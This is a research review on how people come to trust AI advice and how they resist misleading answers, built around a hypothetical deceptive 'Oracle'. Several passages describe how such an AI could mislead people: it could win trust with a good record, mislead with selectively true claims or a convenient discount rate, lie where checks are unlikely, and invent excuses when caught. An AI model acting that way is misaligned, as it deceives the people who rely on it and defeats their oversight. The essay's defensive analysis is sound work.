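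*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) scored trust by how far people moved towards a computer classifier's answer and away from the truth. On this measure, people trusted every version of the classifier that was 97% accurate more than any that was 76% accurate, and every version that was 76% accurate more than any that was 3% accurate. Accuracy also affected trust more than whether the classifier's explanations were faithful to how it worked.

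In an unplanned analysis, Yin and colleagues also found signs that people trust a model more after learning that it did better than they did, unless it fell far short of its advertised accuracy. This suggests that people judge a model's record against their own. An Oracle that answered easy questions perfectly might then gain little trust, because its readers would have got them right too. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments had an advantage over such an Oracle, because they could be right where people had been confidently wrong.

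Many people know an AI's record only as a published score. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues told different groups that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and told one group nothing. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. After people saw that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 predictions, the stated accuracy still mattered, but it explained only about a quarter as much of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer as before. Paying people a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction made no detectable difference, which is slight evidence that the lack of payment didn't distort Jones and colleagues' results.

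People sometimes misjudge what an accuracy figure means. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Telling them the machine's accuracy made them trust its predictions more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%. The increase almost vanished when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

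Information about accuracy can also change what people believe about an AI without changing what they do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI was right 73% of the time when it judged that someone was over 21. People who received information about its accuracy estimated this figure at 71% on average, compared with 65% for people who didn't. Yet both groups moved about equally far towards the AI's recommendations. The six-point difference in belief may be too small to produce a visible difference in behaviour.

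Trust also seems to build up over a run of good explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in an AI's answers to 40 questions, some with sound explanations and others with misleading ones. The previous explanation had almost no effect on how much people trusted the current one. But longer runs of sound explanations correlated with higher trust in the next answer (0.32), and longer runs of misleading ones that people had spotted correlated with lower trust (−0.28).

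These correlations are moderate, and they don't show that the runs caused the changes. The researchers counted a misleading explanation as spotted if the participant gave it a low trust rating. A generally distrustful person would therefore have long runs of "spotted" explanations and also rate the next one low, even if the run had no effect.

People can partly recover when a good adviser turns bad, if it stays bad for long enough. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's help suddenly dropped. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials as they adapted. If an AI gave only one misleading answer, people would have no earlier ones to learn from. Distrusting everything the AI says can also mean losing the benefit of good advice. In an art experiment that Liu also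 reanalysed, the people who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

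## How much do readers trust an AI before it has any record?

A record can raise a reader's trust only if there is room for it to rise. The AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a record. Other researchers have studied what readers base their trust on at that stage, sometimes with an AI whose answers were nearly all wrong. If readers believe such an AI because it sounds friendly, cites sources or just gives an answer, a deceptive Oracle may not need years of correct answers before it can mislead them.

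### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. Some could also get an answer from an AI. The researchers used a model that got these questions wrong almost every time and didn't tell participants its name.

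In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

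| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI got about a third as many answers right as people without it. Their confidence averaged 76 out of 100 in the third experiment, the only one that measured it, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

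Some of this may not be trust. If a wrong answer is scored no worse than a blank, it makes sense to copy the AI even when you think it is probably wrong. But that doesn't explain the high confidence, or why people with the AI got fewer answers right, which means that some of them gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

People won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with the AI still answered at least 92% of the questions. Based on the third experiment's figures, the average person with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 8 cents.

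Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, those with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they got more answers right. So people could do better than the AI when they had a reason to try, though they still did worse than people who had no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. They don't claim to know why the AI had so much more influence. People may have trusted it, or its fluent answers may have stopped them from noticing their own doubts. The questions were also obscure, so most participants knew little that they could check the AI's answer against.

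### A friendly voice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how credible people find an AI's first answer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes their experiment with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational than when it was less so.

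The assistant was new and gave only one answer, so it had no record of its own. The comparison shows that tone made a difference, but it doesn't show that most people believed the claim about ginger. A volunteer testing an app also has less reason to be careful than someone with cancer.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had to click a verification button before they could continue, some could choose to click it, some saw only a small warning icon, and the rest had neither a button nor an icon. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. The others accepted or rejected health advice from an untried assistant without clicking the button.

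Friendlier systems may be less accurate, which would make friendliness a misleading cue. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A reader who goes by tone could therefore prefer the less accurate of two versions of the same system. A deceiver can also sound friendly without giving anything away, whereas Garbo's handlers had to give the Germans real information to keep his record good.

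### Citations that seem to fit

Doctors can draw on more knowledge when judging an AI's answer than people guessing the colour of a turtle can. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on a language model, and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

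Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right, so they had no feedback from which to learn its record. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and textbooks that the passages came from, so that a famous title wouldn't make a passage seem more authoritative.

CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first but not both.

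| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it. They had checked the citation, because the experiment required them to read and rate every passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even when the passage doesn't prove it.

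Relying on the citations was still a good policy on average. When a citation seemed to support CORA and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). But the same reliance misled the physicians when CORA was wrong. CORA chose its passages in an honest search for evidence, whereas a strategic answerer could choose them for how convincing they looked.

The experiment can't show that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because the researchers didn't vary the citations and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already starting to agree with the answer may have rated its citations more highly. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right.

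### Arguments for a conspiracy

An AI can also persuade people by giving many reasons. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true.

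The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Experiment | Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

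In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting it. Large changes of mind were somewhat more likely to be towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check facts during a conversation, so made-up facts persuade them about as well as real ones.

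Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting theories by about two-thirds and left its success in refuting them roughly unchanged. The drop was partly due to the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. In those conversations, people's belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points.

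When the model did make the case with accurate claims, its effect was 64% as large as that of ordinary GPT-4o. It stressed suggestive facts and left out the context. Such answers mislead mostly with true statements, like the Oracle's account of the bridge that passed its inspection in March. A reader who checked each statement would find little wrong, so the answers would barely hurt the answerer's record of correct statements.

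GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models followed their instructions, so readers can't count on every AI to protect them this way.

The people in these experiments had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they were easier to persuade than committed believers or sceptics. They also heard a long argument, with about a dozen checkable claims per conversation. The apparent evidence may have changed their minds as much as any trust in the AI did.

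### Cheap belief or a borrowed reputation

These results could mean that people accept a fluent answer because accepting it is easier than doubting it, and that a friendly tone or a plausible citation is enough to convince them. A record of correct answers would then add little. An Oracle could mislead people about as well on its first day as after ten years, much as the Germans accepted Garbo's inventions before he had any true reports to send.

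But many participants had probably used AI systems before these experiments, or knew people who had, and had found them right more often than not. They may have applied that experience to the new system, as a patient trusts a new pharmacist because earlier ones filled her prescriptions correctly. On this second reading, participants trusted the AI's first answer because of the record of AI systems in general.

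The film experiments fit this reading better than they first appear to. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. It was therefore reasonable for participants to expect an AI to know such things. The researchers had given them an unusually inaccurate model without telling them its name.

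The second reading is hardly more reassuring about deception. If accurate systems earn trust for all AI, a strategic answerer can use that trust without having earned any itself, and a suspicious reader would have no false credential to check. Wiping the answerer's history or replacing it with a new model wouldn't remove the trust.

A general reputation is weaker evidence than a system's own record. Suppose a reader has asked other assistants 1,000 questions and found 950 of the answers correct. She can reasonably expect a new Oracle to be right about 95% of the time if its makers built it the same way and for the same purpose. But she can infer little from those answers about an Oracle whose owner's goals differ from hers.

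Accuracy isn't the only thing that builds an AI's reputation. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, people rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust rose by 0.37 points when the AI had argued against their theory and by 0.52 when it had argued for it. People may trust AI more after a false answer if they don't find out it was false.

Both readings can be partly true, and an AI's record still matters under either. Most of the people who believed an AI so readily had no firm view of their own. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, a confirmed perfect record made a large difference when the AI contradicted a confident belief. A deceptive AI would need its own record mainly for claims that readers have good reason to reject.

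### Telling the two apart

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments to see whose beliefs moved furthest. People who already trusted AI moved further in whichever direction it argued, as we would expect if they came to the experiments with AI's reputation in mind. But frequent AI users moved less, although they had more experience of its correct answers. They may also have seen more of its mistakes, or learned that it will argue for whatever it is told to.

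In Wang's *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, and those already familiar with it found it more credible. Costello and colleagues found the opposite for experience. Familiarity could have increased trust in Wang's study, or people who trusted ChatGPT could have used it more. The two results may also differ because Costello and colleagues' models were trying to persuade people, whereas Wang's participants were asking for an assessment.

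Comparing AI with human advisers doesn't settle whether readers trust an AI before it has any record. In Sánchez's example, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it came from an AI or a human. This could mean that the doctors believed advice without needing a record, but they may have relied on reputation in both cases, since human experts have a good reputation too.

A better test would follow the same people for years while AI systems improve. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Utz (2026) surveyed 618 users of conversational AI, 485 of whom remained in the fourth round. Within a round, people's ratings of the AI's intelligence and of how enjoyable it was helped explain the link between seeing it as a tool or a social actor and finding it credible. Utz found no support for this explanation when following individuals over time. Comparing experienced and inexperienced users on one day,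 as Wang did, may therefore be a poor guide to how experience changes a person's trust.

Such a survey would also need to record each person's experience with other AI systems. If a reader's trust in an unfamiliar AI rose after she confirmed other systems' answers and fell after she caught them in errors, that would support the reputation reading. If her trust stayed the same regardless, that would suggest she believes an AI without needing evidence that such systems are reliable.

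Researchers could also repeat an old experiment without changing the AI's answers. If new participants believed the same script more readily in 2030 than in 2026, the script couldn't be the reason, but a better general reputation might be. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) did something similar for tone by closely repeating an earlier study of chatbots that speak for a brand. A human-like voice still improved people's attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than before. People may have grown used to friendly chatbots, which would make tone a less powerful cue. However, the study measured attitudes to a brand, and people can like a brand without believing its chatbot.

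A quicker experiment would give everyone the same wrong answers and vary only the stated source. One group would hear that the answers came from a leading current model, another from a chatbot built in 2015, and a third from a stranger with no special knowledge. If fluency alone makes an answer believable, all three groups should believe the answers about equally. If people rely on what AI systems have recently got right, belief should be much lower for the old chatbot than for the current model.

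## Does trust earned on checkable questions spread to uncheckable ones?

A reader who has confirmed an Oracle's answers about tax law may then ask it whether she should sell her company, a question whose answer she can't look up. A deceptive Oracle would benefit if her trust in its tax answers spread to its advice about the sale.

No study found so far has tested whether people who have seen a long record of confirmed correct answers go on to trust advice that nobody can check. Existing research covers related questions, mostly whether trust carries over from one checkable subject to another.

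### From one answer to another

Seeing how a language model answered one question seems to change people's expectations only about closely related questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, on 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change.

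The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably affect people's estimates for a question about metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect their estimates for arithmetic. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

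When people did generalise, they sometimes went wrong. Seeing a model work out a figure in economics made them more confident that it could do a basic sum, but Llama-2 got the economics right and the sum wrong. Vafa and colleagues compared how eight models performed with predictions of what people would expect of them. GPT-4, the most capable, matched those expectations best when all mistakes counted equally. It came last when mistakes were so serious that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure it would be right, though the eight scores were very close. Those models are long out of date, and people may generalise differently now that they know AI better.

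Each person in that study saw one answer before revising an estimate, which is little to generalise from. Some answers may also affect trust much more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI by what humans find hard, so they take success on a hard task or failure on an easy one as strong evidence of its overall ability. An Oracle might therefore gain wider trust by answering one question that humans find hard than by answering a hundred routine ones.

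### One intelligence or many skills

People also seem to expect an AI that does better in one subject to do better in others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12, participants estimated how many a partner had got right, and two-thirds of them then learned the partner's real score. The partner was either another person or an AI of about the same accuracy.

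These people noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the actual patterns were similar for both. For example, someone who wouldn't ask a good tax lawyer for medical advice might ask an AI that is good at tax law.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, also measured how much of this trust carries over. A person who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than someone else did at the end of one task typically rated it 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, a record that raised a person's estimate by 30 points in one subject would raise it by 9 to 12 points in the next.

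Some of that link could come from people who rate every AI highly. But the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted what people expected on the next, apparently because it changed their beliefs about the AI. The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, since the same system did all three tasks and a badly made system might do badly on all of them.

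Participants learned the right answer after every question, so anyone who had carried over too much trust could correct it. They revised their estimates slowly, at about half the rate implied by Bayes' rule. Someone who asks an Oracle about selling her company isn't told the right answer afterward, so even modest misplaced trust could last.

### When one part fails

Engineers face a similar question about whether trust in one automated aid spreads to others in the same cockpit or car. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish component-specific trust from system-wide trust. If her adaptive cruise control failed, a driver with component-specific trust would doubt only the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust would also doubt the car's other automated systems.

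Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested this with 36 people who flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. People trusted a reliable aid less when the other one was unreliable, which fits the idea that they trust a system as a whole. However, the unreliable aid made up half of the system, so judging the whole system by it may have seemed reasonable.

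Later studies made the unreliable aid a smaller part of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect also appeared with four gauges, and with eight gauges when only one aid was unreliable. In two further studies, 94 people imagined a flight, some with oxygen masks that dropped by mistake, and another 120 imagined driving a rental car, some with a faulty fuel light. People who imagined a fault trusted the other equipment less. These two studies recorded only what people said about imaginary events, but the gauge experiments found the same pattern in simulated tasks.

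Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. In 13 studies with 3,724 people, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise the failures of government AI more broadly than those of human officials. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that immoral behaviour by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general.

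All of this evidence concerns lost trust. Vafa and colleagues' figures suggest that trust gained from correct answers may spread less far. If distrust does spread, a wrong answer about tax would make readers warier of an Oracle's advice about selling a company, but a strategic Oracle would take care to get the tax question right.

### Asking an AI for a verdict

Many people already ask AI about matters that have no agreed answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In the paper's terms, a person treats a language model as an oracle if she asks it for an interpretation, judgement, decision or finished message instead of asking for help reaching her own. For example, she might ask whether her manager was unfair to criticise her. If she asked what might make such criticism fair or unfair, she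 would be using the model as an aid to her own thinking.

In one experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while the others believed it was another participant because it posed as one. Those who knew asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a human.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to be right because it is used for factual questions, and that this expectation carries over into personal matters. Their experiment doesn't test that. Testing it would require showing some people an AI that got facts right and others an AI that got them wrong, before anyone mentioned a dilemma.

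Other explanations are plausible. People may think it rude to ask a stranger to make personal decisions for them, but not mind asking a machine. The AI playing a human may also have replied in a way that made people less likely to ask for a verdict. Warmth may matter too, because people who described AI in warmer terms were more likely to ask it for a verdict.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 volunteers sent to AI systems between December 2022 and August 2026. The share that asked for a verdict rose steadily, as we would expect if years of good answers had built up trust. But the models also changed over those years, and a model's behaviour can affect how people use it. In a three-week study that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed, people asked for verdicts in 4.4% of messages to a balanced AI, 5.4% of messages to one that always affirmed them, and 5.5% of messages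 to one that challenged them.

Cheng and colleagues also measured only requests for a verdict, not whether people followed it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also evidence that AI advice can influence moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent. If inconsistent advice can have this effect, an Oracle might not need a good record to influence people on questions of value.

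### A test without right answers

Jones and colleagues varied an adviser's record and confirmed it, but all their questions had objectively correct answers. Extending their method to questions of policy or value would be harder, because researchers couldn't score anyone's final answer as right or wrong.

Researchers could still measure an AI's influence on uncheckable questions by randomly choosing which side it takes. Suppose two groups use an AI for several weeks and learn after each factual question whether it was right. It is right 95% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Both groups then ask it whether a city should build a sea wall. The AI recommends the wall to half of each group and advises the other half against it, using the same arguments in both groups.

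If 70% of people favour the sea wall after the AI recommends it and 40% favour it after the AI advises against it, the AI's influence is 30 percentage points. A larger gap in the group that saw the better record would show that trust had spread from the factual questions to the question about the sea wall. Researchers could repeat the test with a question that people consider purely moral, to see whether trust spreads less to that kind of question.

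### From theorems to a sea wall

In 2026 AI systems built a strong record in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Because a computer has checked the proof, mathematicians can accept it without trusting the AI or OpenAI.

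The check shows only that the proof is correct, so it can't settle the dispute over credit that Live Science also describes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Suppose a city asks the same AI about its sea wall. The AI's mathematical record is good evidence that it can do long, difficult reasoning, which would help with parts of the question. But if Dreyfuss and Raux are right, many people will infer much more from that record, because few tasks are harder for humans than solving a famous open problem.

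One reason for caution is that a proof checker removes failures before anyone relies on them. If only one in 20 of an AI's attempted proofs is correct, but its developers publish only those that pass the check, readers will see a perfect record. When the same AI advises a city about a sea wall, no such check filters out its mistakes, so the city could be relying on the equivalent of an unchecked proof.

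This record, like other checked records, is much better evidence of competence than of honesty. Its error rate also may not apply to a question so unlike a proof.

The city could check some of the advice, such as the engineering calculations, but the answer may depend on how much weight to give future losses, which it can't check. Suppose the wall would cost $200 million and prevent $1 billion of flood damage 60 years from now. Economists usually reduce a future loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, the damage counts as about $550 million today and the wall is worth building, but at 5% it counts as about $54 million, less than the wall would cost.

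The choice between those rates depends partly on how much the interests of people 60 years from now should count, which can't be settled with a proof checker. An AI acting to stop the wall could assume 5%, and anyone who checked its arithmetic would find no mistake.

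## What helps readers resist a misleading answer from a trusted source?

People often trust a machine less after they catch it in an error. An Oracle could therefore lose some of the credibility it had earned over years by giving one false answer, but only if a reader notices. Readers can improve their chances of noticing by choosing carefully which answers to check and by practising on examples of failures. Developers can also design an Oracle so that it gains less by misleading people. Some of these safeguards catch accidental errors but do little about deliberate deception, and the strongest ones limit what people can ask.

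### How much trust does an error cost?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people react to seeing a forecasting program make mistakes. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

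People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was clearly more accurate than the participants. This was generally true even of people who had just seen it outperform them. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes reduced confidence in that person in only one.

Distrusting a source after seeing it err would protect readers less from a very accurate Oracle, because they would rarely see it err. The model in Dietvorst and colleagues' study typically missed a student's true rank by more than 20 percentile points, so people saw it fail repeatedly. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would be more likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it predict every outcome exactly right.

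*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how long people trust an AI less after it makes confident mistakes. People saw an AI's answers to 60 questions about invented facts, along with how confident it was in each. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned whether it was. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its answers were more likely to be right when it was more confident. But some people saw it answer questions 11 to 15 wrongly with high confidence. From question 41 onwards, they still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such run of mistakes.

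A single confident error did much less damage, lowering bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. A strategic answerer that misled people only once might therefore keep most of their trust, even if they caught the misleading answer. The result might differ for an Oracle that had never been wrong before, since this AI's users were already used to errors.

Later research also suggests that people are fairly forgiving of an AI tool's errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool's success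 rate had stayed the same, each use would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. People therefore undervalued the tool most when it had failed least. Failures on easy diagrams didn't clearly lower bids more than failures on hard ones, although Dreyfuss and Raux's argument suggests they should.

In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering a language model's made-up facts had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a significant amount of trust. One participant said the experience had made them "a bit suspicious" but that they used ChatGPT as much as before.

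An explanation can also restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot did something that lowered people's trust in it. Those who heard an explanation later rated their trust at 7.89, close to its original level, while those who heard none rated it at 6.21. Each group had only 19 people. A strategic answerer could make up an explanation, as the double agent Bronx did when she blamed a slightly drunk officer for her false report.

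Someone who stops using a good, honest AI after one accidental error will make more mistakes without it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people trusted an AI less after its advice had made their prediction worse, and that they then did worse on the next task.

In most of these experiments, the researchers showed people which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues found that when nobody pointed out the errors, an adviser that was always wrong stayed about as persuasive as one that was always right. An Oracle's errors therefore reduce its persuasiveness only if readers discover them.

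### Which answers should a reader check?

Suppose a reader checks a random 5% of an Oracle's answers, and a check always exposes a false one. If the Oracle gives 20 false answers by accident, she has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one, and the more answers she checks, the better she can estimate its error rate. But if a strategic answerer gives her a single false answer, she has only a 5% chance of catching it. To have an even chance, she would have to check half of all the answers.

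A reader who checks 5% of an AI's answers can do much better by choosing which ones to check than by checking at random. If she asks 1,000 questions a year, she can make 50 checks. Suppose a false answer to any of 40 of those questions could ruin her. Random checks would cover about two of the 40. She could instead check all 40 and spread the other ten checks across the remaining questions.

A strategic answerer that worked out this rule would mislead her on the forty-first most important question. She can discourage this by checking less important answers at random, more often when more is at stake. The table shows how likely a check must be to make a lie not worth telling. It uses the earlier example, in which a deceiver's future credibility was worth 19 times as much as being believed in one period.

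| Deceiver's gain from the lie | If she checks after acting | If she checks before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10% | 9% |
| 9.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 19 | 100% | 50% |
| 171 | No rate is enough | 90% |

Checking an answer before acting on it works better than checking afterwards, because a lie caught in time gains the deceiver nothing. If the reader checks afterwards, the deceiver loses its credibility but keeps what it gained, and a large enough gain is worth that loss. Checking afterwards is also too late for a decision like the sale of a company.

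These rates deter only an Oracle that cares about being believed in future. If it doesn't care, she will stop only the lies she happens to check. The rates also work only if she does the checks. When Liao and Sundar made verifying a health assistant's answer optional, more than half of the participants didn't do it.

### Can practice make readers more careful?

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people supervise a machine better after seeing it fail. They trained 23 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated air supply, with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training, and for the rest it failed to announce two faults out of ten.

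In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also found that failures had particularly strong effects, in an experiment that varied how long people used a similar aid before it failed.

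But the practice didn't help against a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they'd had. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

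So practice for an Oracle's readers would have to include plausible false answers, since a deceptive Oracle would give those. Even this might not be enough, because a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. These mixed results suggest part of the reason, though 23 students are too few to confirm it.

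People are also more watchful when a machine's performance keeps changing, as the 1993 flight-simulator experiments showed. Developers could use this effect by making an Oracle less accurate from time to time. However, readers would lose some correct answers, and because they would expect errors, a strategic Oracle could pass off misleading answers as honest mistakes, as the dishonest guru does in Benabou and Laroque's model.

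### Deciding first and slowing down

A reader who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's will notice when the two differ. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which measures that make people stop and think, such as this one, reduced over-reliance. But answering first doesn't protect people if they trust the adviser enough. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments always answered first, and two-thirds of them still gave up a correct belief they felt almost sure of when an adviser with a confirmed perfect record contradicted it.

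Srinivasan and Thomason found something similar in experiments where each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they made a decision, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, even though they had always made their own diagnosis first.

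The researchers then adjusted the AI's behaviour to the person's trust. When trust rose above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. When trust fell below 5, it gave reasons in favour of its answer. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, people answered two-option science questions. When their trust was high and the AI wrongly contradicted them, they gave up their correct answer 42% of the time with the added reasons and 56% without. In a separate experiment, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. Objections generally helped less when the AI gave them every time.

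This is a promising way to deal with accidental errors, though each group had only 20 or 30 people. It takes little time because it interrupts only people who are likely to be too trusting. The main practical problem is identifying them. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to report their trust after every answer, and their attempts to infer it from behaviour worked poorly. Everyone also learned the correct answer each time, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

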